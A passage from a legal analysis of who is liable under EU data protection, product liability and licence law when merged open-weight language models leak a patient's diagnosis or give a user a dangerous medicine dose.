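Someone who thinks each contributor should answer for its own stage can accept most of this and reply that it changes little, because *Fashion ID* limits a joint controller's duties to the operations it helps to determine. Responsibility would still be divided by stage, except where two stages meet. The clinic and the merge operator might share responsibility for one publication, but the clinic alone would answer for training on the letters, and the app company alone for its app's output.

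The later history of the IAB Europe case strengthens this reply. The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the association €250,000 in 2022, and the case returned to a Brussels court after the CJEU's ruling. According to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also a joint controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, a protocol for auctioning advertising space. IAB Europe was not a controller of that processing even though it had written its framework to help such auctions comply with the GDPR.

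Supporters of joint control can respond that these limits followed from the facts of Fashion ID's case. Fashion ID had no influence over what Facebook did with an IP address after receiving it, whereas the clinic's choice of letters still affects what the app can reveal, however often people copy the weights. The UK regulator used similar reasoning when it suggested joint control for closed models. A court could also adopt the EDPB's "macro-level" view and treat the clinic's upload, the merge and the app as one set of operations with the common aim of giving people medical answers.

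This is the best argument for making the clinic jointly responsible for the leak itself, but to accept it the CJEU would have to go further than it did in any of the five rulings. Facebook's later processing also depended on data that the shop had helped it to obtain, and the CJEU still held that the shop's responsibility ended with the transmission. The Court looks at whether a party helped determine the purposes and means of the later operation. The clinic supplied the letters that made the leak possible, but it made no decisions about the app.

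## The case that the last substantial modifier becomes the manufacturer

The user who took the wrong dose needs the law on defective products, because data protection law does little for them whether the contributors are separate or joint controllers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the PLD, holds liable a product's original manufacturer and anyone else who substantially changes the product and then supplies it. In a chain of models, that rule points to whoever last changed the weights, since that person decided what the finished model would be. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, law professor Hacker and operations management professor Holweg argue in detail for applying the rule to AI.

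### What counts as a defective product

Software is a product under the PLD whether it runs on the user's phone or on a company's servers. The Austrian app maker Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, which the PLD replaces. Information, however, is not a product, and the PLD's preamble lists media files, e-books and "mere source code" as examples of information.

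The app company would have a weak argument if it invoked that exclusion by comparing the wrong dose to a misprint in a medical e-book. The software produced the answer while running, and the preamble gives software's capacity to cause "damage through its execution" as a reason for regulating it. A bare file of weights is less clearly software, because the preamble mentions AI systems but not AI models, and weights do nothing until a program runs them. Hacker and Holweg read the PLD as covering models too. If a court disagreed, the weights could still be a component of the app, since any intangible item integrated into a product can be a component.

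A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than the particular user, is entitled to expect. A court considers, among other things, how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. If a company offers an app for health advice and the app recommends a dangerous dose in reply to an ordinary question, it looks defective on all of these points. A notice telling users to check with a doctor wouldn't be enough to make it safe. The company also couldn't defend itself by saying that the model was unpredictable, because under the preamble, manufacturers are liable for harm from products they design to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

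Still, no language model answers every question correctly, and a court may have to decide how many mistakes the public should expect. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New product liability law"), on the German technology site ifun.de, that only the first judgments will show when software faults justify compensation.

### Which harms the directive covers

The PLD plainly covers the user's bodily injury. It covers psychological damage only if doctors recognise and certify it, property damage only if the owner doesn't use the property exclusively for work, and destroyed or corrupted data only if the data isn't in professional use. It doesn't cover the loss of the defective product itself. Compensation includes resulting costs such as medical bills and lost income. National law decides whether it also includes pain and suffering, but can't cap the total.

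The PLD doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses themselves. The PLD wouldn't make the agent's seller compensate them for those losses.

A privacy breach alone is outside it too, and the patient can't present the leak as destruction of data, because the preamble distinguishes the two. If the disclosure caused a medically certified depression, though, the patient could argue that the claim was for psychological injury and that the leak was only its cause. The wording allows for that argument, but no court has ruled on it.

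The user has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Regardless of when they learned, the right to sue ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. When someone substantially modifies a product and supplies it again, a new ten-year period starts for the modified version.

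### When and where the new rules apply

The PLD applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive still covered only products released before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that substantial modifications or updates after the start date may bring them under the new rules. If the base developer released its model in 2025 and the merge operator published the merge in 2027, the merge would be a new product, but the base developer could argue that the old law still governs the base model. The PLD has no specific rule for an old component inside a new product.

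One private party generally can't sue another under a directive until a member state has written it into national law. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 member states less than four months before the deadline (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament then passed the new law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria still had only a ministry draft and no government bill before parliament.

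National laws may be stricter or more lenient than the PLD only where it allows, and one permitted difference could matter a good deal for AI. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may restrict or exclude this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for almost all products. An app company that blamed an undetectable defect in its model could therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland.

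### Who is liable, and how they can defend themselves

Article 8 of the PLD makes the manufacturer liable for a defective product. The manufacturer is whoever develops or produces the product, or presents it as their own by putting their name on it. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built into the product, and the maker of such a component is liable too if the component made the whole product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, though it isn't obvious who counts as the importer of a Chinese model that anyone can download.

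Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service also counts as a manufacturer. Someone who repairs a product without substantially modifying it does not.

The condition about control causes a problem for open weights. The PLD's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and an open licence expressly permits modifications. The clinic could therefore argue that it fine-tuned the model with the base developer's authorisation, so the developer remained in control and the clinic never became a manufacturer. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. This only partly answers the clinic's argument, because an open licence gives explicit permission.

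A better answer is that the clinic's argument is too broad. If a general permission were enough, the base developer would "control" changes it had never heard of, including the removal of its safety training, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to open-weight models. A court would probably look for consent to something more specific, as in one of the preamble's examples, where a maker of smart appliances agrees to let another company supply their software updates.

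Anyone who falls under Article 8 can try to prove one of the defences in Article 11. Five are relevant to a chain of models:

- The manufacturer never put the product on the market or into service.
- The defect probably didn't exist when the defendant released the product.
- Scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The measure is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the defendant happened to know.
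- A component maker can show that the fault came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions its manufacturer gave.
- A modifier can show that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the product's release if the defect came from software, updates or substantial modifications within its control. A base developer that kept such control would remain exposed to liability long afterwards.

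If several parties are liable for the same harm, Article 12 makes each of them liable to the injured person for all of it. If the user loses €60,000, they can recover the whole sum from the app company, which can then seek a share from the other liable parties under national law. An outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the app company owes the user, but the user's own carelessness may.

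### Hacker and Holweg's single test

A modifier becomes the manufacturer under the PLD only if the change is "substantial". A change is substantial if the relevant product safety rules treat it as such. If those rules set no threshold, the PLD's own two-part test applies. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

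Hacker and Holweg argue that the relevant safety rules for AI are those in the AI Act. Although the PLD's preamble refers to the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products in general, they regard the AI Act as more specific safety legislation, and a specific rule normally takes priority over a general one. They conclude that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also be a new manufacturer under the PLD, provided the other conditions of Article 8(2) are met. One advantage is that a company that fine-tunes a model would have one threshold to check instead of two. They also think it would be odd to apply one definition to AI inside a consumer product and another to AI everywhere else.

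Hacker and Holweg then need a way to decide which modifications are substantial under the AI Act. They accept the European Commission's approach, which relies on how much computing power the modification used, as one way for a modifier to become a provider. They don't accept it as the only way, because a very small fine-tune can make a model much more dangerous. They also considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise, but rejected this as too heavy a burden on smaller companies.

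Their own proposal combines the computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of who might be harmed and how. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways something can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to notice. A modification is substantial if it crosses the computing threshold or if the review finds a major risk.

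Hacker and Holweg would usually treat fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data as an insubstantial modification. Fine-tuning on news reports about named people would be substantial even if it took little computing, because the model might generate false claims that someone committed a crime. In their example closest to the dosage injury, a company trains a chatbot using human feedback but leaves out psychological warning signs, and the chatbot sometimes gives suicidal advice. They would typically treat the company as a new provider, and so as a new manufacturer.

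Under this test, the clinic's fine-tune is very likely a substantial modification, since its training data consists of medical letters about identifiable people. Merging isn't among the eleven kinds of modification and new development that Hacker and Holweg classify. It involves no training, so the computing threshold is of little use, but a review would surely reveal the danger of combining medical fluency with a companion model's tendency to reassure people. Whoever merged the models would then also be a manufacturer.

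The argument is weakest where it relies on the AI Act, which defines substantial modification only for high-risk AI systems. Hacker and Holweg extend the idea to general-purpose models by analogy, and they accept that only the CJEU can settle whether the analogy is right. If the CJEU rejected it, courts could fall back on the general safety regulation or on the PLD's own test. Both also depend on increased risk, so the result might often be the same. Under the PLD's test, however, a change isn't substantial if the original manufacturer foresaw it in its risk assessment. The clinic could therefore avoid becoming a manufacturer if the base developer had carefully assessed medical fine-tuning, but not if the developer had been careless.

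A strict match between the two laws could also free most fine-tune uploaders and merge operators from liability as modifiers. If the computing threshold alone decided who is a provider, very few of the uploaders and almost none of the merge operators would qualify. Hacker and Holweg seem aware of this, because they accept elsewhere in the paper that someone who isn't a provider may still be liable as a manufacturer. That position is hard to reconcile with a one-to-one match, but it is more sensible. The AI Act requires paperwork and testing in advance, and there can be good reasons to spare a small contributor those duties without denying compensation to the people it injures.

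### The dosage injury under two readings

The app company is a manufacturer in any case, because it developed the app and is responsible for whatever it built into it. The legal position of the earlier contributors depends on how a court describes the merge.

On the component reading, the base model, the clinic's fine-tune and the hobbyist's adapter are all components of the merge, and the merge is a component of the app. Producing the merge is enough to make the operator its manufacturer, however small the change. If the base model already recommended twice the safe dose, its developer is liable alongside the others. The developer could argue that the fault came from the design of the merge, for instance because the operator chose a λ that let the companion's style override the original model's caution.

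On the modification reading, the base model is a finished product that the clinic and then the operator altered. Each becomes a manufacturer only if its own change was substantial. The base developer can defend itself by showing that the model it released probably gave safe answers about this medicine.

| Contributor | Component reading | Modification reading |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Liable as manufacturer of the app | Liable as manufacturer of the app |
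| Merge operator | Liable if the merge was defective, whatever the size of the change | Liable only if the merge was a substantial modification; can argue that the defect is in an unaffected part |
| Clinic | Liable if its fine-tune was defective and made the app defective | Liable if its change was substantial and its version was already defective |
| Hobbyist | Liable if the adapter was defective and made the app defective | The same, since the adapter is a separate file and not a modified model |
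| Base developer | Liable if the base model was defective; can blame the design of the merge or the app | Liable if the defect existed at release |

The table does not account for the exemption for free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may well protect the hobbyist and the merge operator.

Even under the modification reading, the original manufacturer remains a manufacturer alongside the last modifier, because Article 8(2) makes the modifier "a manufacturer" without releasing the original one. Hacker and Holweg likewise divide liability by cause. They would hold the original model's provider liable if the unmodified model gives the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases, and the modifier liable if only the modified model does. If both contributed, both may be liable for the full amount. The injured user can still sue the app company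 in each situation, so the division mostly affects who ultimately pays.

### Why the merge formula makes the choice hard

A merged model can be described as a base model with two modifications or as a mixture of two components. The merged weight of 0.52 in the first section fits both descriptions, because it is the base value plus half of each fine-tune's change and also the midpoint of the two fine-tuned values. A court therefore can't tell from the weights which description is correct.

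Rearranging the general formula shows how the base model's share depends on λ:

merged = (1 − Σλᵢ) × base + Σ λᵢ × fine-tuneᵢ

The base model's share is 0.4 if the operator sets both λs to 0.3, zero if both are 0.5, and −0.4 if both are 0.7. It would be strange for the base developer's liability as a component maker to depend on a setting that somebody else chose, especially as both fine-tunes started from the base developer's weights.

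The component reading can still apply after the original values are lost, because the PLD's definition of a component includes raw materials, which often lose their form in the finished product, as flour does in bread. Averaging is a bigger problem for the modification reading, because the operator's special defence requires a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The merge generally changes every weight that the fine-tunes changed. Passthrough merges, which stack whole layers from different models, leave blocks of weights intact, but each block may behave differently because its input now comes from different layers. The defence would work better if "part" could mean a behaviour. The operator could then show that the base model already gave the same wrong dose, which is close to Hacker and Holweg's test of causation.

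It is also unclear which product the merge operator modified, since it gave equal weight to the clinic's model and the hobbyist's, and neither is more obviously the original. The component reading avoids this problem and seems to fit an averaged merge better. The modification reading suits the clinic's fine-tune, which started from a single model. A court could use both readings in the same case, treating the clinic as having modified the base model and the merge operator as having made a new product from other people's models.

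### Whether the last modifier is the wrong person to pay

A merge operator may be a private individual with a laptop, no insurance and no access to the training data, while the base developer may have billions in revenue and a safety team. Holding the operator liable for a medical accident therefore looks unfair, and it may not prevent many accidents. Hacker and Holweg themselves provide an economic argument for placing responsibility on the base developer. They defend the AI Act's duties for base developers by appealing to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. One developer can fix a problem at its source, whereas a thousand companies that build on the model would each have to fix it again. Yet they also think it right that small companies stay fully liable for the products they modify.

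These two views are compatible if the fault comes from combining the models. The base developer can easily fix a wrong dose in its own model, but it can't test a merge that doesn't exist yet. The operator has the base model, both parents and the merged model, and can test all four with the same hundred dosage questions. Hacker and Holweg recommend this kind of comparison, with a lighter version for small companies based on consequence scanning and template documents. Only the operator can decide not to publish the merged model.

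This reply deals better with the operator's lack of information than with its lack of money. A judgment against someone with no assets doesn't pay the user's medical bills. Joint liability helps the user much more here than the rule on modifiers does. The app company chose to sell health advice, can insure itself and build the cost into its price, and has to pay in full even if the operator was mostly to blame. The objection is more serious when the app company is insolvent too. The PLD allows member states to set up compensation schemes for that situation but doesn't require them to.

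A merge operator with little money could still face a claim from the app company for the operator's share of the compensation. The PLD lets a small software maker avoid such a claim if the company integrating its software agrees to waive it. The merge operator never negotiates with anyone, so it would have to put the waiver in its licence. Larger base developers already disclaim liability in their licences. Those disclaimers can't reduce what the injured user receives, but they might defeat the app company's claim against the developer. The PLD's rule on waivers refers only to small companies, so for larger ones the effect depends on national law and the licence's terms.

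## The case that licences should settle who answers

If a merge operator can put a waiver in its licence, licences could perhaps settle the other questions of responsibility too. They are the only rules that every contributor to a composite model has accepted, at least in principle. The clinic and the merge operator each chose the terms on which they published their weights, and each accepted the base developer's terms by using the base model. In contrast, the clinic never asked to become a joint controller, and the merge operator did not want to be a manufacturer. Licences also suit people who build on strangers' work, because anyone who downloads the weights can receive a standard licence with them, without negotiating.

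There is also an economic argument for disclaimers. The hobbyist gives the adapter away, so has no revenue from it to pay for insurance, and doesn't know whether people will use it for bedtime stories or medical advice. If publishing it could lead to a €60,000 claim, it would be sensible not to publish. A disclaimer leaves the risk with the app company, which can cover it in its price. Free software has relied on this arrangement for decades, and it's hard to see how unpaid contributors could share their work without something like it.

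### What the main licences provide

Apache 2.0, MIT and similar permissive licences make up over 60% of the licences that uploaders report on Hugging Face, according to Laufer and colleagues. The short MIT text, as reproduced in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the software if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text in every copy. (By "merge", the drafters meant combining program code, not models.) The licensor supplies the software "as is" and accepts no liability for it.

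Apache 2.0 is longer and separates two protections. Under its warranty disclaimer, contributors promise nothing about the quality of the work. Its limit on liability means they owe the recipient no damages if the work causes harm, unless the law requires it, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Every contributor grants the licence directly to every recipient, so the clinic can rely on these clauses against the app company even though the merge operator stands between them. Anyone who redistributes the work may sell a guarantee with it, but only on their own behalf, and they must cover any claims against other contributors that result from the guarantee.

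OpenRAIL, short for Open Responsible AI Licence, is a family of licences that include a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative of it must include those restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice. A hobbyist who chose that licence for the companion adapter would have prohibited the app company's use of it.

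Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to Gemma models before Gemma 4, impose a similar duty to pass on restrictions. Their broad definition of "Model Derivatives" covers modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and other models made to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights or training on its output. If a user breaks any term, Google may end the agreement, and the user must delete Gemma and all derivatives in their possession. The terms do not include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses from third-party claims.

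Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires users to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" their use or distribution of the model. They must also display "Built with Llama", and any model they make with it and distribute must have a name that starts with "Llama". The agreement doesn't define "derivative works". After termination, the user must delete the "Llama Materials", which are Meta's own model and documentation or any portion of them. It's unclear whether an averaged merge still contains a portion of the original, whereas Google's wording plainly covers the merge.

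### The licences of the leading models in 2026

Google has since dropped its special terms for new models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that Gemma 4 would use Apache 2.0 and praised the licence's "well-understood terms". Meta uses both standard and custom licences. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0. But in October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) put the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License, whose commercial terms let many but not all developers use the model for free.

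In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot added a condition to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a different licence.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, measured by downloads, licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing those that allow any use, but Gemma has since switched to a licence that allows any use. Older models also remain available under their original terms, so someone merging models in 2026 can easily encounter all of these licences. Rights can also depend on location. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. An EU clinic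 would have no permission to fine-tune one, although EU residents may use products that contain it.

### Merging two models with different licences

Suppose the base model in the running example is under Apache 2.0, and the clinic and the hobbyist each chose a licence without knowing of the other. If the licences are enforceable, what the merge operator may publish depends on the combination:

| Clinic's fine-tune | Hobbyist's adapter | What the operator may publish |
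|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | MIT | A merge for any use, with both licence texts and all notices |
| CC BY-NC (no commercial use) | MIT | A merge for non-commercial use only |
| Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL with a ban on medical advice | A merge that carries the ban |
| CC BY-SA (share-alike) | OpenRAIL | Nothing, unless one of them grants an exception |
| No licence | MIT | Nothing, unless the clinic gives permission |

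The share-alike combination fails because the two licences conflict. CC BY-SA requires the operator to publish an adaptation under the same or a compatible licence without extra restrictions, while OpenRAIL requires the operator to add restrictions. If the two models were kept side by side, each could have its own licence, but an averaged weight of 0.52 can't be divided into a part under the clinic's licence and a part under the hobbyist's.

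The non-commercial and OpenRAIL combinations allow a lawful merge, but one that is useless to the app company, which wants to earn money by giving health advice. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a real merged model, EvoLLM-JP, with one parent under a Microsoft licence for non-commercial research only. The developers therefore released the merge on the same basis. They then built a second merge using only parents under MIT or Apache licences, which performed similarly, and released it under Apache. This solution requires a substitute parent, and an operator may not find one for a model trained on one clinic's letters.

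None of these licences sets a minimum share below which a parent model's terms stop applying. Even if the operator gave the clinic's changes a λ of 0.01, the clinic's terms would still seem to apply. If both λs were 0.5, the base weights would cancel out, and the operator might argue that the merge contains nothing of the base model. That argument would probably fail under the older Gemma terms, because the merge would still be a work "based on" Gemma. It would have a better chance under the Llama licence, which does not define "derivative works", but that licence's naming duty covers any distributed model that someone used Llama to create or improve.

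An operator who reads only the parent models' licence labels may also miss terms that apply. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) used a model whose page lists an Apache 2.0 licence. The researchers treated it as also subject to Meta's licence because it derives from Llama 3.1. A merge operator would likewise have to check the terms of the base model and every model in between.

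### How often the terms get lost

The argument for licences depends on their staying with the weights, but researchers have found that restrictive terms often don't. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and its parent and found that the two had different licences in 14.98% of them. When Gemma's licence was replaced, the new one was most often Apache or MIT, neither of which includes Google's restrictions.

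More terms disappear when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched 136,375 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for popular Hugging Face models. They compared the licences on 362,424 links between a model and a project and classed 35.5% as violations. Most violations involved a project that used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, but carried only a permissive licence itself. Only 0.4% of projects using such models kept an AI-specific licence.

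The 35.5% figure needs some caution. The rate fell to 3.2% when the team applied the compatibility rules of an EU licensing tool, which leave out AI-specific terms. The team also counted a project as using a model if its code loads the model by name. Such code often fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the project may never redistribute them and may have no duty to pass on the licence. Still, anyone who installs the project sees a permissive label and no warning of the model's restrictions.

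A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern in 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every type with stronger obligations survived in under 7%. Applications kept a model's AI-specific licence 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has one of these licences, and of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence. The sample covers popular models that disclose their training data, and only about 7% of models on Hugging Face do so. The rates could be higher or lower for less popular models.

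*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher figure, with at least one licence conflict in 52% of 68,778 chains. But its strict method counts a missing licence as a conflict and even flags MIT combined with Apache, which many developers mix without trouble. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of publication. The 52% figure is therefore better evidence of careless labelling than of widespread infringement.

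Careless labelling can hurt the people disclaimers are meant to protect. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Large companies can also leave it out. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out to Google that one of its Gemma 4 pages gave the licence as Apache 2.0 but had no licence file.

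The disclaimer is in that missing text. If the clinic typed "apache-2.0" into a form and uploaded nothing else, it would have to persuade a court that the label alone bound the app company to the limit on liability. It might succeed, because the licence is famous and a professional developer can easily look it up. The argument is much weaker for custom terms that an intermediate uploader has removed.

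### The patient and the injured user

Even with perfect records, the licences would not bind the patient or the injured user, since neither accepted them. The app company could try to limit its liability through its own terms of service, which the injured user probably did accept. But Article 15 of the PLD bars both contracts and national law from excluding or limiting a company's liability to the injured person under the directive, so a clause capping compensation at €100 would have no effect.

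The model licences don't clearly go further. Google's limit covers liability "to you", meaning the licensee. Meta's excludes lost profits and indirect or punitive damages, but doesn't mention direct damages such as the cost of medical treatment. Both companies' disclaimers also apply only as far as the law allows. Licences do have one indirect effect on injured people, because a contributor's licence helps determine whether the contributor can use the PLD's exemption for free and open-source software.

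Contracts are no more effective against the GDPR. A licence could name whoever downloads the clinic's weights as their sole controller, but the EDPB's guidelines treat contract terms as evidence of who decides. Parties can't escape a controller's duties with wording that doesn't match the facts. If the clinic and the merge operator are both responsible for the same harmful processing, Article 82 makes each liable to the patient for all the damage. They can then divide the cost between themselves.

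Google's and Meta's terms don't assign GDPR roles, but they require users to obey the law. If the base model was under either set of terms and the clinic trained on the letters unlawfully, the clinic also breached the model's licence. The developer could then end the clinic's permission to use the model and demand that it delete its copy, though other people's copies would remain.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

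Copyright would make licences much stronger, because it binds everyone. Someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes even if they have never seen the licence. Whether model weights qualify for copyright is uncertain. EU copyright protects an author's own intellectual creation, and the CJEU tests for this by looking for free and creative choices. In *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012), it held that the labour and skill of drawing up football fixture lists were not enough by themselves to justify protection.

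Comparing a base developer to a photographer gives only limited support to the developer's claim to copyright in a model's weights. A photographer earns copyright by choosing the light and the angle, although a machine records the picture. A base developer also makes many choices, including the training data, the model's design and when to stop training. But a photographer can roughly predict the picture, whereas nobody at the base developer decided that a certain weight should be 0.50 or could have predicted it. The comparison helps the merge operator even less, because the operator's only creative choice may have been to set two λs to 0.5.

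The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the CJEU limited it to investment in finding, checking and presenting existing material, not in creating new data. Training looks more like creating data, so it is doubtful that this right applies either.

If weights attract neither right, licences can still work as contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU allowed a website's owner to use a contract to restrict the use of an unprotected database. Missing licences matter most here, because a contract requires acceptance. If the operator removed the base developer's terms, the app company can say that it never agreed to them. Google's older terms address this by covering Gemma's weights "regardless of the source" and treating any use as acceptance, but a court may not agree that someone accepted terms they had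 no reason to know about.

A missing contract also hurts contributors who want protection. Without one, the hobbyist can't hold the app company to a ban on medical advice, and the base developer can't enforce an indemnity.

### Moving the cost between contributors

Where the licence terms bind the other contributors, they can change who bears the final cost. Suppose the injured user sues the base developer for €60,000 because it has the most money, and the court finds that a fault in the base model partly caused the injury. Under a licence like Llama's, the developer would pay the user and then claim the €60,000 from the app company under the indemnity clause. That clause makes no exception for faults in the licensor's own model, so on its wording the app company would bear the whole loss. Apache and the older Gemma terms contain no general indemnity, so under them the developer could recover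 only whatever share national law allows.

The clinic, the hobbyist and the merge operator also used or distributed the base model, so the developer could seek the same reimbursement from any of them. This conflicts with the argument that licences protect unpaid contributors. A private individual may have some defence, because EU law doesn't hold consumers to unfair standard terms, but someone who publishes models might not count as a consumer. Some countries, including Germany, also review standard terms between businesses. An indemnity is worth only what the person who gave it can pay. Meta's agreement also doesn't list the indemnity section among those that survive termination, so if Meta ended a licence for breach, it might lose its protection against claims that arise from later use.

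Disclaimers work best for losses that no injured person is claiming. After the leak and the wrong dose, the app company may have to withdraw its product, refund its subscribers and rebuild it on another model. If it used the merged model under Apache terms, it will probably have to bear those costs itself, unless it can show that a contributor acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

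## Whether model weights are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so the arguments for separate and for joint controllers both assume that the weights contain some. Nobody seriously doubts that the clinic's letters are personal data, or that a named patient's diagnosis in the app's answer is. The dispute is about the file that comes between them, which consists of 8 billion numbers. If those numbers are anonymous, anyone may store, share or merge them without complying with the GDPR:

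| Operation in the running example | If the weights are anonymous | If they contain the patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic trains on the letters | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| Clinic publishes its weights | GDPR doesn't apply | GDPR applies |
| Merge operator downloads, merges and publishes | GDPR doesn't apply | GDPR applies |
| App company stores the merged weights | GDPR doesn't apply | GDPR applies |
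| App gives a stranger the diagnosis | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |

Whether weights are personal data matters most to the merge operator, because it neither trained on the letters nor ran the app. If the weights were anonymous, most of the case for joint control would also fail, because it rests on the download and publication of weights. The patient could still ask the app company to stop revealing the diagnosis, but couldn't ask anyone to remove it from the weights.

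### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection published in July 2024, makes the fullest case that model weights are anonymous. It first explains that software cuts text into tokens, which are fragments usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". These fragments also occur in many other words, and during training the model learns how they tend to follow one another. Depending on the context, the likelier continuation of "Mü" may be "ller" or "he", which makes *Mühe*, the German word for effort.

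The commissioner concludes that the model doesn't store Mia Müller's name anywhere. If it produces the sentence "Mia Müller has lied", it has generated the sentence anew rather than retrieved it. A model also differs from an encrypted file, which the right key restores completely, because no key can turn a model back into its training data.

The legal part of the argument compares tokens with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas a token like "ller" points to nobody, and its ties to other tokens reflect the patterns of a language. Personal data must "relate" to a person, and the commissioner thinks weights fail this requirement, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has the means to identify people. Denmark's authority had taken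 a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

Researchers have made models reproduce their training text, including personal details. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection accepts that this happens, particularly with fine-tuned models, but doubts that it proves the models store personal data in the legal sense. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. Reproducing real training text usually takes a targeted attack by someone with expertise, time and the original training data to check the results against. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the commissioner points out that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the experts or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting round a model's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. Since the CJEU disregards means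 of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, the commissioner would disregard such attacks too.

On this view, data protection law does not apply to a company's storage of a language model on its server. People can demand access, correction or erasure only for an AI system's inputs and outputs. Training must still comply with the GDPR, and the commissioner advises companies to install filters against data extraction anyway.

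The argument about tokens would also imply that an ordinary letter stored on a computer is not personal data. The computer stores the letter as a string of numbers, one for each character, and the number for "M" refers to nobody. The letter is personal data because of the order of its characters. Similarly, if training on letters about patients has made one patient's diagnosis a likely continuation of that patient's name, the weights hold a fact about the patient, even though no one can point to the particular numbers responsible.

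The argument about effort is better, but it fits the running example badly. The stranger asked the app an ordinary question and did not attack the model. The clinic's model is also a fine-tune, and the commissioner concedes that this kind of model can reproduce training data. The clinic can check an answer against the letters it has on file.

Other German regulators have been less reassuring. Baden-Wuerttemberg's data protection authority said in October 2024 that numbers that encode data can make a person identifiable, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

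### The EDPB's test for a model

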